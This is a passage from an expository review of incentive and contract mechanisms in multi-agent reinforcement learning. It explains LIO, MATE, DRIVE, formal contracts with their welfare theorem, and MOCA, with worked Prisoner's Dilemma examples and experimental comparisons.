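A one-sided version of the game isolates the problem of delay. Only the first agent can use the door or pay, and only the second can pull the lever. A LIO payer with an ordinary learner as recipient quickly reached a joint return of nearly 9. A policy-gradient payer with a give-reward action failed, and LOLA found the solution in two of its 20 runs. Another payer kept its behaviour fixed while the recipient played many episodes, then learned from its own average reward in test episodes at the end of the block. This payer had a longer horizon but no model of how the recipient learns. It improved,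 though much more slowly than LIO, which is good evidence that the delay was the obstacle.

The fresh episode also mattered. When a version of LIO used the same episode to update both the recipient and the payer, the payer did worse, its results varied more, and it paid the recipient more than was needed to change its behaviour.

In the one-sided game, the recipient ended up worse off than if it had never moved, which would have earned it 0. Its average reward stayed below zero even with the incentives included. Yang and colleagues explain that the payer needed to give more than 1 only early in training. When the incentives later fell below the penalty for moving, a rational recipient would have stopped, but this one had a habit of going to the lever and explored too rarely to discover that staying put was better.

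Cleanup was a harder test because the agents had to learn from images. Yang and colleagues ran each method five times on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, with two agents and episodes of 50 steps. They removed turning and tagging, and an agent had to go to the river to clean, which left the apples to the other. One LIO agent became a cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they gathered considerably more than ordinary agents or agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion, and came close to a centralised learner trained on the joint reward. The ordinary agents learned to clean, but then both rushed for the apples.

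The evidence comes from only five runs with two agents, in a version of Cleanup considerably smaller than that of Hughes and colleagues. The payer's incentive function also received as input which agent had fired its cleaning beam, so it didn't have to infer this from the image. One of the give-reward baselines received the same input and still did worse.

Yang and colleagues tested what the payer had learned to pay for by pairing it during training with three scripted partners. One cleaned waste, one fired the beam but missed, and one only moved around in the river. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the payer gave clearly more to the partner that cleaned than to the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was also paying for misses. Its real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so nothing in training corrected the mistake. The incentive function seems to be accurate only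 for behaviour that the recipient still sometimes shows. In the Escape Room, where agents explored more, the payments stayed correct.

### What the payer still can't work out

The cost weight $\alpha$ is hard to set because, at the start of training, a payment has an immediate cost but no measurable benefit until both agents learn what it does. Too large a weight shrinks the incentives to zero before they have any effect, while a weight of zero does nothing to discourage pointless payments. Yang and colleagues found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, so the payer bears only a tiny part of what it gives. They suggest adapting the weight during training but do not test this.

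The payer also looks only one update ahead, so it assigns almost no value to a payment that would change the recipient's behaviour after ten updates but barely changes it after one. Yang and colleagues propose holding the incentive function fixed for several updates and taking the gradient through all of them.

Recipients can't refuse an incentive, but Yang and colleagues note that a more capable agent might accept or reject incentives depending on how it judges the giver. They leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit other agents.

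### Letting the recipient answer

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, object that LIO and gifting work in only one direction, since the recipient can neither respond nor penalise anyone, and that LIO requires observing every agent's actions. They propose MATE instead, the token protocol that Kölle and colleagues used as a comparison in their matrix games. MATE requires only messages between neighbours, and the recipient answers every payment in the same time step.

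Each agent keeps a value function $V$, an estimate of the return it can expect from its present situation. After every step it computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{present situation})$$

which is positive if things have gone better than expected. An agent sends its token, of fixed value *x*, to all its neighbours when $\delta_t$ is at least zero. A neighbour replies with $+x$ if its own $\delta_t + x$ is at least zero, and otherwise with $-x$. The agent then learns from

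$$r^{\text{MATE}} = r + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j$$

where $x_j$ are the tokens it received and $y_j$ the replies to its own. Because only the worst reply counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to cost the sender *x*, however many others are content. Phan and colleagues chose this rule so that a majority can't outvote an agent that is being exploited. It also limits what an agent can gain from tokens to 2*x* per step.

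In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a token of 1, a lone defector gets 0 and sends its partner a token. The partner got −3, and the extra 1 isn't enough to make up for that, so it replies with −1. The defector ends up with −1 and the partner with −2. Two cooperators each get −1 from the game, plus 1 from the other's token and 1 from the other's reply, for a total of 1. With tokens, an agent does much better by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and no worse if its partner defects.

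A MATE agent pays according to a rule, so it avoids LIO's problem of learning which payments work. It learns instead which of its own actions its neighbours will tolerate, which is much easier because their replies arrive immediately and become part of its own reward.

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE matched the published results of LIO and LOLA, while agents with gifts and agents with no payments ended in mutual defection. A version of MATE in which agents compared their latest reward with their past average, instead of using a value function, also ended in mutual defection. The protocol evidently depends on agents being able to judge how an event will affect their later rewards.

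The difference was larger in the Coin game. Two or four agents, each a different colour, move around a grid where one coin of a random colour appears at a time. An agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. MATE agents had the highest joint reward, with LIO second, and took the largest proportion of coins in their own colour. In the two-agent game, the LIO results suggest that one agent took most of the coins and paid the other to stay out of the way.

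In Harvest with six agents, most of the methods did about equally well. When there were twelve agents, those using LIO, those using gifts and those without payments all improved for a while and then declined, apparently because they tagged each other more and stripped the orchard of apples. MATE agents kept their gains. The comparison looks reasonably fair to LIO, because the settings shared by all methods were tuned for LIO and ordinary learners, and MATE adopted them.

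MATE also tolerated some disruption. When messages in four-agent Coin failed 80% of the time, joint reward under MATE stayed at or above zero, while under LIO it fell below that of agents acting at random. Phan and colleagues also let one agent break the protocol, for example by ignoring replies so that nobody could penalise it. This reduced cooperation in Coin but made no difference in Harvest. Their measures describe the group, so they don't show whether the agent that broke the protocol benefited, which is what a self-interested agent would base its choice on.

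### A token of the wrong size

MATE's weak point is that somebody has to choose the token value *x*. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) compared tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In four-agent Coin, only a token of 1 worked well. With any other value, joint reward was lower than that of agents moving at random. Small tokens left the agents nearly as selfish as ordinary learners. With large tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move away and then collected the coins alone.

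A wider range of token values worked well in Harvest, from 0.5 to 2. At 4, most agents stopped pursuing apples because they earned more reward by exchanging tokens with a neighbour while doing nothing else. Only agents with nobody in view picked greedily, since they had no one to exchange tokens with. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's reward, so two idle agents can keep increasing each other's reward without producing anything.

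One fix is to let agents learn the token's value. Phan and colleagues warn that the agents would then have to agree on one value, because an agent with larger tokens would have more influence over the others. They suggest consensus algorithms, in which neighbours exchange estimates until they agree on a value. *MEDIATE* (2024) aims to remove the need to set the token's value beforehand. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai share this aim in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, and try to adapt the token during training with a method based on social influence. They argue that a fixed, hand-tuned value can limit performance and adapts poorly when the environment changes.

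### Paying the difference

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, whose authors include three of MATE's designers, does away with the token. In its method, DRIVE, an agent whose $\delta_t$ is at least zero sends its neighbours the reward it has just received. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current stretch of training and the reward it has been sent. If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is neighbour *j*'s reply to agent *i*, then agent *i* learns from

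$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{j,i} + \min_j \Delta_{i,j}$$

Suppose a defector gets 0 while its partner, which it has exploited for some time, averages −3. The defector sends 0 and the partner replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward falls to −3 and the partner's rises to 0, so they swap payoffs. Cooperation is now the dominant action, because it earns −1 against a cooperator, where defection earns −3, and 0 against a defector, where defection earns −2.

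The table shows one agent's altered reward in this game and in the same game with every payoff multiplied by ten. MATE's token is 1 in both games.

| | No payments | MATE | DRIVE | No payments, × 10 | MATE, × 10 | DRIVE, × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Agent cooperates alone | −3 | −2 | 0 | −30 | −29 | 0 |
| Agent defects alone | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −30 |
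| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

In the larger game, MATE's token of 1 is too small to offset the gain from defecting, so defection is dominant again. DRIVE's transfers grow with the payoffs, so the incentives stay the same as in the smaller game.

With two agents, DRIVE is also a funded payment, since one agent gains whatever the other loses. This no longer holds with more than two agents. A defector with two exploited neighbours loses only the larger of the two differences, while both neighbours receive compensation, so new reward enters the system.

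The proof that cooperation becomes dominant assumes that the exploited agent's average has already fallen to −3. After a long run of mutual cooperation, that average is about −1. An agent that then defects once gets a reply of about −1, which leaves it with about −1, almost exactly what it would have got by cooperating. DRIVE therefore barely punishes an isolated defection, though it punishes persistent exploitation heavily. This is partly deliberate, because averaging prevents a single lucky or unlucky step from triggering a large transfer.

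The experiments covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 training epochs. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coin and Harvest, though MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest and DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coin.

The rewards then changed during training in one of four ways. They grew steadily to five times their original size, decayed to about 2% of it, started at ten times the original and rose in steps, or swung up and down, repeatedly dropping close to zero. DRIVE's results barely changed under the first three schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards nearly vanished and then recovered. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest under steady growth. In the other cases it became much worse, sometimes worse than agents with no payments. LIO maintained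 its performance in four-agent Coin but deteriorated in the other games.

LIO's failure may be partly due to the set-up, which limited an agent's payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 3. Once the payoffs are ten times as large, cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 10, so no payment within the limit could make up the loss. The experiment shows that LIO as published depends on the scale of the rewards, but it doesn't rule out that a version with an adjustable maximum would work.

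The schedules also suit DRIVE, because every agent's rewards change by the same factor at the same time. DRIVE subtracts one agent's reward from another's, which makes sense only if both use the same unit. If one agent's rewards were ten times another's for comparable outcomes, its neighbours would treat it as an exploiter. The MATE paper had already noted that agents who value events differently would need a way to convert between their rewards.

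DRIVE also needs honest reports. In the two-player game, a defector that reports its reward of 0 ends up with −3, while one that stays silent keeps the 0. The DRIVE paper argues that silence brings no stable advantage because the silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange, but the paper's own payoffs for this game favour the silent defector. A neighbour can also penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong by sending a false reward difference. In larger groups, a defector that reports its reward is penalised as long as at least one exploited neighbour answers truthfully. The paper concedes that no scheme based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

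## Why can a binding contract succeed where a gift fails?

DRIVE can't stop a defector that stays silent, because each agent chooses during play whether to take part in the exchange. An agent that can give gifts also decides at every step whether to give, and in equilibrium it gives nothing. With a contract, the agents agree before play who will transfer reward to whom and in what circumstances, and after that none of them can withhold a transfer.

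### What the agents sign

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell define such a contract in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the preprint of *Get It in Writing*. It is a function $\theta$ that assigns each agent *i* a transfer $\theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for every state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The transfers always cancel:

$$\sum_i \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = 0$$

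All payments are therefore funded. The contract can also include a signing payment, a one-time transfer between the agents when the contract takes effect. From then on, agent *i* learns from $r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ instead of $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$.

The original Markov game becomes the last stage of a longer one, the augmented game:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a set of permitted contracts.
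2. Every other agent accepts or refuses it.
3. If all accept, the signing payment takes place and the agents play for the altered rewards. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

An agent that has signed a contract against polluting can still pollute, and the fine then comes out of its reward automatically.

### A fine of 1.5

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Under their contract, a defector transfers 1.5 of its reward to a cooperator. If both agents choose the same action, neither transfers anything.

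| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now the dominant action because it earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. The fine removes the greed, because exploiting a cooperator now brings −1.5 instead of 0. The cooperator receives the 1.5 as compensation, which removes the fear, because cooperating alone is now better than mutual defection. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant.

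Each agent can calculate that signing leads to −1 and refusing leads to −2, so both sign. Both then cooperate, and neither is ever fined. Unlike a gift, which has no effect unless someone gives it, the fine changes the agents' behavior without being imposed.

A promise without a contract would not have the same effect. Suppose one agent announces that if it defects while its partner cooperates, it will transfer 1.5 of reward to the partner. Once the partner has cooperated, the defector has 0 if it keeps its reward and −1.5 if it makes the transfer. A self-interested agent would keep the reward, so a partner that foresees this will ignore the announcement.

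A binding promise by one agent is better, but it can only commit that agent to pay. It can't fine anybody else. A contract can, because the agent that may have to pay has agreed to the terms. (Allowing every agent to make binding offers creates problems of its own.)

### Changing rewards instead of blocking actions

A stricter contract would remove the option to defect. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) tested such contracts in a three-player game in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Each player starts with five chips and, on its turn, either gives one to another player or throws one away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the most share it. Giving away a chip helps a rival, so ordinary learners soon threw all their chips away and got a third of the prize each. Two players that swapped chips could get half each,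 but each would have an incentive to take a chip and give nothing back.

At every step, each agent with access to contracts could propose a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents' offers matched, the environment allowed them to take only the agreed actions. Two agents with access to contracts consistently shared the prize and left a third agent, which had no access, with nothing.

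A contract that only specifies actions works for swapping chips because both signers gain from the swap. Christoffersen and colleagues note that without compensation, an agent signs only if the agreed actions benefit it directly. In the two-player Escape Room, the best outcome gives 10 to the agent at the door and −1 to the agent at the lever. A self-interested agent would not sign a contract that only sends it to the lever, since it can refuse, stay put and get 0. If the contract also transfers 4 units of reward from the agent at the door to the agent at the lever, they end up with 6 and 3, and both will sign.

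Blocking actions guarantees the agreed behaviour. A contract that changes rewards works only if the agents respond to the new rewards, and learning agents may do so slowly or badly.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, for any Markov game in which the agents observe the full state, a rich enough set of permitted contracts ensures that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts added maximises environmental welfare.

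This result is strong because it covers every equilibrium, and many games have both a good one and a bad one. In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, a lone hunter gets −6, a forager gets 1 and two hunters get 2 each. If a contract requires a lone forager to transfer 8 to the lone hunter, the hunter gets −6 + 8 = 2, so hunting earns 2 whatever the partner does. Foraging earns at most 1, so foraging together is no longer an equilibrium.

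The proof has three steps. Let $W^*$ be the highest environmental welfare that any joint policy can achieve, and let $V_i$ be agent *i*'s return in the equilibrium of the original game that follows a refusal. Agent 1 proposes the contract.

The first step sets a ceiling on what the proposer can get. Transfers cancel, so the agents' returns can't add up to more than $W^*$, with or without a contract. Every other agent *j* can get $V_j$ by refusing, so it won't accept less. The proposer's return is therefore at most

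$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} V_j$$

The second step is to find a contract that reaches this ceiling. The proposer picks a joint policy that achieves $W^*$. It can pick one that never randomises, which makes any other action a clear deviation. The contract fines every agent that deviates by at least as much as the deviation could gain it, and passes the fine to the other agents. Economists call this a forcing contract. If all follow the policy, agent *j* earns some return $V_j^*$ from the environment. On signing, agent *j* pays the proposer $V_j^* - V_j$, which leaves it with exactly $V_j$. The proposer ends up with

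$$V_1^* + \sum_{j \neq 1}\left(V_j^* - V_j\right) = W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} V_j$$

which is the ceiling. (The appendix prints the signing payment with its sign reversed, but the argument only works in this direction.)

If $V_j^* - V_j$ is negative, the proposer pays agent *j*. In the Escape Room, each agent gets 0 if it refuses the contract. A proposer that takes the door pays its partner 1 to pull the lever and keeps 10 − 1 = 9. A proposer that takes the lever charges its partner 10 for the door and keeps −1 + 10 = 9. The proposer gets the full joint return either way, so it has no reason to prefer either role.

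The third step addresses the possibility that the other agents refuse the forcing contract, since it leaves them indifferent between accepting and refusing. The proposer can make accepting strictly better by leaving each of them slightly more reward. Because this extra reward can be arbitrarily small, the proposer can get as close as it likes to its ceiling of $W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} V_j$. No equilibrium can give it less than the ceiling, because an offer slightly more generous than the forcing contract would earn it more. The proposer therefore gets exactly the ceiling in every equilibrium. Since each other agent $j$ gets at least $V_j$, the returns add up to $W^*$, and environmental welfare is at its maximum. The others accept the forcing contract in equilibrium because, if they sometimes refused, the proposer could always do better by offering a smaller extra reward and would never have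 a best offer.

Real learners are unlikely to sign reliably when they are indifferent between signing and refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can charge its partner 1 for signing, which leaves the partner at −2 and the proposer at 0. If the partner slightly underestimates what it will earn under the contract, it refuses, and the proposer falls to −2. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study in which a principal learns to guide an agent through a series of contracts, warns that even slight learning errors can be devastating because the principal's payoff is discontinuous in this way. The proposer can guard against such errors by charging 0.9 instead of 1. It gives up 0.1, much less than the 2 it would lose from a refusal, and its partner is then better off signing.

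### Two details about refusal

The proof assumes that $V_j$ is the same whichever contract agent *j* refuses. This holds if policies depend only on the current state, since the original game starts from the same state after any refusal. The result could fail if agents remember the offer. Suppose the original game has two equilibria, one worth 5 to the proposer and 0 to its partner, and the other worth 0 to the proposer and 5 to its partner, while the best outcome is worth 6 in total. The agents might play the first equilibrium if the proposer offers nothing and the second if the partner refuses an offer. The partner would then demand at least 5 to sign, leaving the proposer at most 1. The proposer does better by offering nothing and getting 5, so the agents never reach the total of 6.

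With three or more agents, the order of replies matters too. If two agents answer at the same time and each expects the other to refuse, neither loses anything by refusing, so a good contract can fail in equilibrium. Answering in turn prevents this, because the last agent decides the outcome if everyone before it has accepted, and earlier agents can foresee its reply.

### What if some actions are hidden?

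According to Christoffersen and colleagues, a forcing contract works only if deviations can be detected. When actions are hidden, the contract has to depend on their results, which also depend on luck.

For example, suppose a proposer picks apples and its partner can clean the river or do nothing. Cleaning reduces the partner's reward by 1 and raises the chance of a clean river from 50% to 90%. A clean river is worth 4 to the proposer, so cleaning raises the proposer's average benefit from 2 to 3.6, a gain of 1.6 that exceeds the 1 the partner loses. If the contract can depend on the partner's action, the proposer transfers 1 to the partner for cleaning and keeps 2.6.

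If the contract can depend only on the state of the river, the proposer must pay a bonus whenever the river is clean. A partner that does nothing would still get the bonus half the time. Cleaning raises its chance of a bonus by only 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 2.5 to cover the cost of 1. The partner then earns 0.9 × 2.5 − 1 = 1.25 on average, and the proposer keeps 0.9 × (4 − 2.5) = 1.35. The proposer would get 2 by offering nothing, so it offers nothing, although cleaning would make the pair better off.

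A signing payment solves the problem. If the partner pays the proposer 1.25 to sign, the partner breaks even and the proposer gets 1.35 + 1.25 = 2.6, as much as when it could pay for cleaning directly. So hidden actions need not prevent the best outcome, as long as the proposer can charge its partner in advance.

The problem is harder if two agents share the cleaning and are the only parties to the contract. When the river is dirty, the contract can't single out the idle agent, and it can't fine both because any reward one loses goes to the other. A third agent could collect both fines, but it would then benefit from a dirty river.

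### Which contracts are on offer?

The theorem also requires the set of permitted contracts to include the forcing contract, which is impractical to write out in a game the size of Cleanup. A simpler contract may not lead to the best joint policy.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, keeps the original theorem and adds a second result for general sets of contracts. Richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it doesn't guarantee maximum welfare, but it applies to the limited contracts that people could actually use.

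The proof above suggests why allowing more contracts cannot lower total welfare. If the proposer can demand any signing payment, it can hold each other agent $j$ to a return of $V_j$ under any contract it offers. Its own return is then the total welfare under that contract minus a constant, so it picks the permitted contract with the highest welfare.

This reasoning fails without unrestricted signing payments. Suppose refusing gives both agents 0 and the only permitted contract gives them 3 each. If a second contract is then permitted that gives the proposer 4 and its partner 1, the proposer will offer that one, and total welfare drops from 6 to 5. With signing payments, the proposer would still have offered the first contract and charged its partner 3 to sign it.

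Haupt and colleagues conclude that designing the set of contracts means balancing exploration and exploitation, with incentives no longer an issue. A larger set contains better contracts, but agents have more trouble finding them. The journal version presents a training method meant to help with that search.

### How large must the fine be?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains exactly 1 by defecting, so a fine of 1.5 is plenty. In a long game, one action can affect every later reward, and the proof needs a fine that is large enough for the worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, no agent can earn more than

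$$R_{\max} + \gamma R_{\max} + \gamma^2 R_{\max} + \dots = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

A fine of this size cancels any possible gain from deviating. If rewards can be negative, the gap between the highest and lowest reward takes the place of $R_{\max}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Christoffersen and colleagues use, the fine is 100 times the largest reward. In Harvest, an agent that broke the contract by picking one apple could lose the equivalent of 100 apples.

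An agent that understands the contract never incurs this fine, but a learning agent often does because it has to explore. If it deviates at random in 1% of steps, it loses about 1 unit of reward per step on average, as much as it could earn by picking an apple every step. If agents deviate equally often, the fines they receive from each other roughly offset the fines they lose, but each agent still has to detect the value of an apple in a reward signal that jumps by 100. The worst-case fine is therefore probably a poor choice for training, though it is useful in a proof.

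However, a contract can't sustain cooperation if the limit on fines is too low. Suppose no agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can pay more than 0.8. When both cooperate, their transfers sum to zero, so at least one agent receives nothing from the contract or pays the other. That agent gains 1 by defecting and loses at most 0.8 in transfers, so no contract within the limit makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Human contracts often face such a limit, since an employer can withhold a bonus but usually can't make an employee pay for a bad year.

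### What if enforcement is uncertain?

So far, every defector has paid the fine. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays only 60% of the time, a fine of 1.5 averages 0.9, and defection is dominant again. Raising the fine to 2 brings the average to 1.2 and restores cooperation. Larger fines can make up for missed violations as long as the agents can pay them and the enforcement system rarely fines an innocent agent.

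Hughes and colleagues' second chip-game experiment gives some idea of how learning agents cope when they can break a contract. The environment penalized agents instead of blocking their actions. An agent had six steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 unit of reward if it didn't. Untrained agents act at random and often miss the deadline, so they would learn to avoid contracts before they learned to keep them. To prevent this, the experimenters made pairs of free agents suggest a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least 50% during training.

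The agents first agreed to throw chips away, which they were already doing, and later agreed to swap them. Two-player alliances formed, but the agents gave fewer chips than when the environment blocked other actions. Hughes and colleagues think this was probably because agents didn't always keep their contracts, so some greed and fear remained. The penalty for breaking a contract was as large as the entire prize, which suggests that agents broke contracts because they had learned imperfectly, not because they gained from it. Nobody received the penalty, whereas the victim of a defector gets 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma contract.

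Outside a simulation, someone also has to establish whether an agent broke the contract. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a commentary from an American think tank, argues that a contract is enforceable only if there is evidence of a violation, and that data logs, model weights and an AI system's own explanations are unlikely to meet legal standards of proof. It adds that many AI systems behave probabilistically, which makes a deliberate violation hard to tell from an accident. The commentary does not test these legal claims, but they bear on the theorem's assumption that violations can be established and fined. In a Markov game, this assumption holds because the program that computes the rewards has access to every action and collects every fine.

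### The proposer takes the whole gain

The theorem guarantees the highest total reward, but not an equal division of it. In the proof, each of the other agents gets $V_j$, the same as it would have had without a contract, and the proposer gets the entire gain from cooperation.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Proposer | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fine of 1.5, no signing payment | −1 | −1 | −2 |
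| Fine of 1.5, other agent pays 1 to sign | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The two agents are identical except that one makes the offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. If they swapped roles, their payoffs in the last row would swap too. The right to refuse protects an agent from ending up worse off than before, but gives it no share of the improvement. An agent that does badly in the original game has a low $V_j$, so it also gets poor terms.

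One way to make the returns more equal is to limit the transfers, for instance by banning signing payments. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents still cooperate and split the gain equally. But Christoffersen and colleagues caution that limiting transfers for fairness may reduce welfare, and it does in the river with hidden cleaning. If the partner can't pay 1.25 to sign, the proposer would have to let it keep that amount as profit, so the proposer prefers to offer no contract. The ban then makes the returns more equal only by lowering the proposer's from 2.6 to 2, since the partner gets 0 either way.

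Choosing the proposer at random would avoid this loss. The theorem holds whichever agent proposes, so the total would stay at its maximum, and each agent would have the same chance of taking the gain. In any single game, though, the agents not chosen would still gain nothing from cooperating.

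## Can learning agents find good contracts in practice?

Agents can divide the gain from a contract only if they first find a good one. The theorem that contracts lead to the highest total reward assumes they can, because they know what every contract is worth to them. Learning agents have to find this out by playing, and they play badly at first.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup offers to pay its partner for each piece of waste the partner removes. Early in training, the partner still moves almost at random, so it removes little waste even at a good price. Few apples grow, and both agents end the episode with about as much as they would have had without the contract. The proposer sees no benefit and makes the offer less often. The partner then gets less practice at cleaning for pay, so the contract keeps producing poor results.

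Christoffersen and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), directly to games with contracts added. This worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where playing well under a contract takes a single decision. It did much less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. They attribute this to the proposer settling on an offer while agents' estimates of a contract's value are still unreliable.

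### Practise first, negotiate later

Their remedy, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), separates learning to play under contracts from learning to choose them.

1. **Play under random contracts.** The algorithm draws a contract at random and puts it into force without asking any agent. Each agent's policy takes the terms as an input alongside the state, so one policy learns to respond to every contract. The method is "multi-objective" because each contract gives the agents different rewards to maximize. A contract that does badly early in training still gets as much practice as any other.

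2. **Freeze play and negotiate.** The agents stop changing how they act in the game. The proposer learns which contract to offer, and the others learn whether to accept. Since play is now fixed and fairly competent, the rewards that follow a contract are a much better guide to its value.

Learning is harder in large groups because every agent must accept the contract. If seven agents each accept with a probability of 50%, all seven accept less than 1% of the time, so the proposer learns almost nothing about its offers. MOCA therefore samples two of the other agents and uses only their probabilities of accepting, which raises the chance of acceptance to 25%. This makes learning easier, but during training an agent outside the sample can't block a contract that harms it.

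Christoffersen and colleagues gave nine-tenths of the training to the first phase, a split they describe as arbitrary.

### How much the designers built in

Instead of writing a fully detailed contract, MOCA's agents choose one number, θ, in a rule that the researchers wrote for each game.

| Game | The researchers' rule | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* agents | A defector pays θ, split equally among the others | 0 to *n* |
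| Public Goods | An agent pays θ for each unit it fails to invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | An agent pays θ for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | The other agents pay θ for each piece of waste an agent removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays each car θ times the car's distance behind it when it reaches the merge | 0 to 100 |

In Cleanup, the rule already specifies payment for cleaning, sets the unit of payment and divides the bill equally, so the agents only have to find a price. At the highest price with eight agents, each of the seven payers gives up about 0.03 of an apple per piece of waste cleaned. Yang and colleagues' payers had a harder task because they had to learn which acts to pay for.

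The Harvest rule contains even more of the solution. An agent would need long experience of the orchard to learn when picking becomes destructive, but the researchers set that threshold themselves, at four neighbouring apples within a radius of 5. They also capped the fine at 10 apples, a tenth of the worst-case fine in the proof.

The agents also had help in Harvest and Cleanup, where they received prepared information, such as the position of the nearest apple, and didn't have to learn from images. Harvest also had no tagging beam. The experiments therefore test whether agents can find a good transfer amount for a remedy that the designers already know. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this approach won't scale to games where the source of the inefficiency is less obvious, and suggest that agents learn which features of a state a contract should depend on.

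### Results in five games

In the Public Goods game, each agent invests between 0 and 1, and every unit invested returns 1.2 units, which the group divides equally. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind cars that can drive at most a quarter as fast. The ambulance loses 100 for every time step it takes to pass the merge, while a car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance through raises the total reward but makes the cars worse off, so they have no reason to do it unless the ambulance compensates them.

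Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting. They compared MOCA with plain contracting, gifting, separate training on each agent's own reward, and joint training, in which a single controller chooses all agents' actions to maximize their total reward. Gifts could be as large as contract payments, except in Emergency Merge, where a lower cap of 10 per step helped the gifting agents. Training lasted 1 million steps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods. For the three longer games, the paper gives both 5 million and 10 million steps.

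In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting reached the best total for all three group sizes, far above gifting and separate training. In large groups, however, a total close to the best is weak evidence that every agent cooperated. If all *n* agents cooperate, each gets *n*, and if all defect, each gets 1. In a mixed group, cooperators get 0 and defectors get *n* + 1. Eight cooperators therefore earn 64 in total, while one cooperator and seven defectors earn 7 × 9 = 63. A fine slightly above 1 is enough to make one agent cooperate when everyone else defects, because it then collects the fine instead of a payoff of 1.

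The longer games are better evidence. MOCA did at least as well as joint training in almost every setting, and often much better, including in versions of Harvest and Cleanup where plain contracting failed. It did better than gifting and separate training in all of these games except two-agent Harvest. In Emergency Merge, where good driving is fairly easy to learn, MOCA, plain contracting and joint training did about equally well.

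Selfish agents with contracts can beat a joint controller that maximizes the total reward because the controller has more to search through. Eight agents with only two actions each have 256 joint actions. Under a contract, each agent explores only its own actions. The controller had a larger neural network than the others, but that evidently didn't make up for the harder search. The controller's score is only what one algorithm found and may be well below the best possible total, so beating it does not show that MOCA came close to the optimum.

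### Where MOCA did worse

In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute this to the grid being large enough for two agents to pick apples without getting in each other's way. There was little conflict for a contract to resolve, as in Willis and colleagues' small groups.

Public Goods is a more informative exception. Joint training did better than MOCA there, particularly in larger groups, but no better than plain contracting. The best behavior is trivial, since every agent should invest everything, but MOCA's agents have to learn the right response to every contract they might draw. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that it helps in this game to focus early on the contracts that seem promising.

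The payoffs support them. Investing one more unit returns 1.2/*n* to the investor and spares it a payment of θ, so it is worthwhile only if

$$\theta > 1 - \frac{1.2}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.4 with two agents, 0.7 with four and 0.85 with eight. If the first phase draws θ evenly between 0 and 1.2, about 67% of contracts make investing worthwhile with two agents, 42% with four and 29% with eight. In the largest group, MOCA's agents would therefore spend most of their practice on contracts under which a selfish agent should invest nothing.

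In an additional experiment with a Stag Hunt, contracting did at least as well as joint training and clearly better in large groups, while gifting did no better than separate training. A lone hunter in the two-player version gets 0, so the risk is mild, and Wang and colleagues found that gifts didn't help when the risk was low.

### Learning what to pay for

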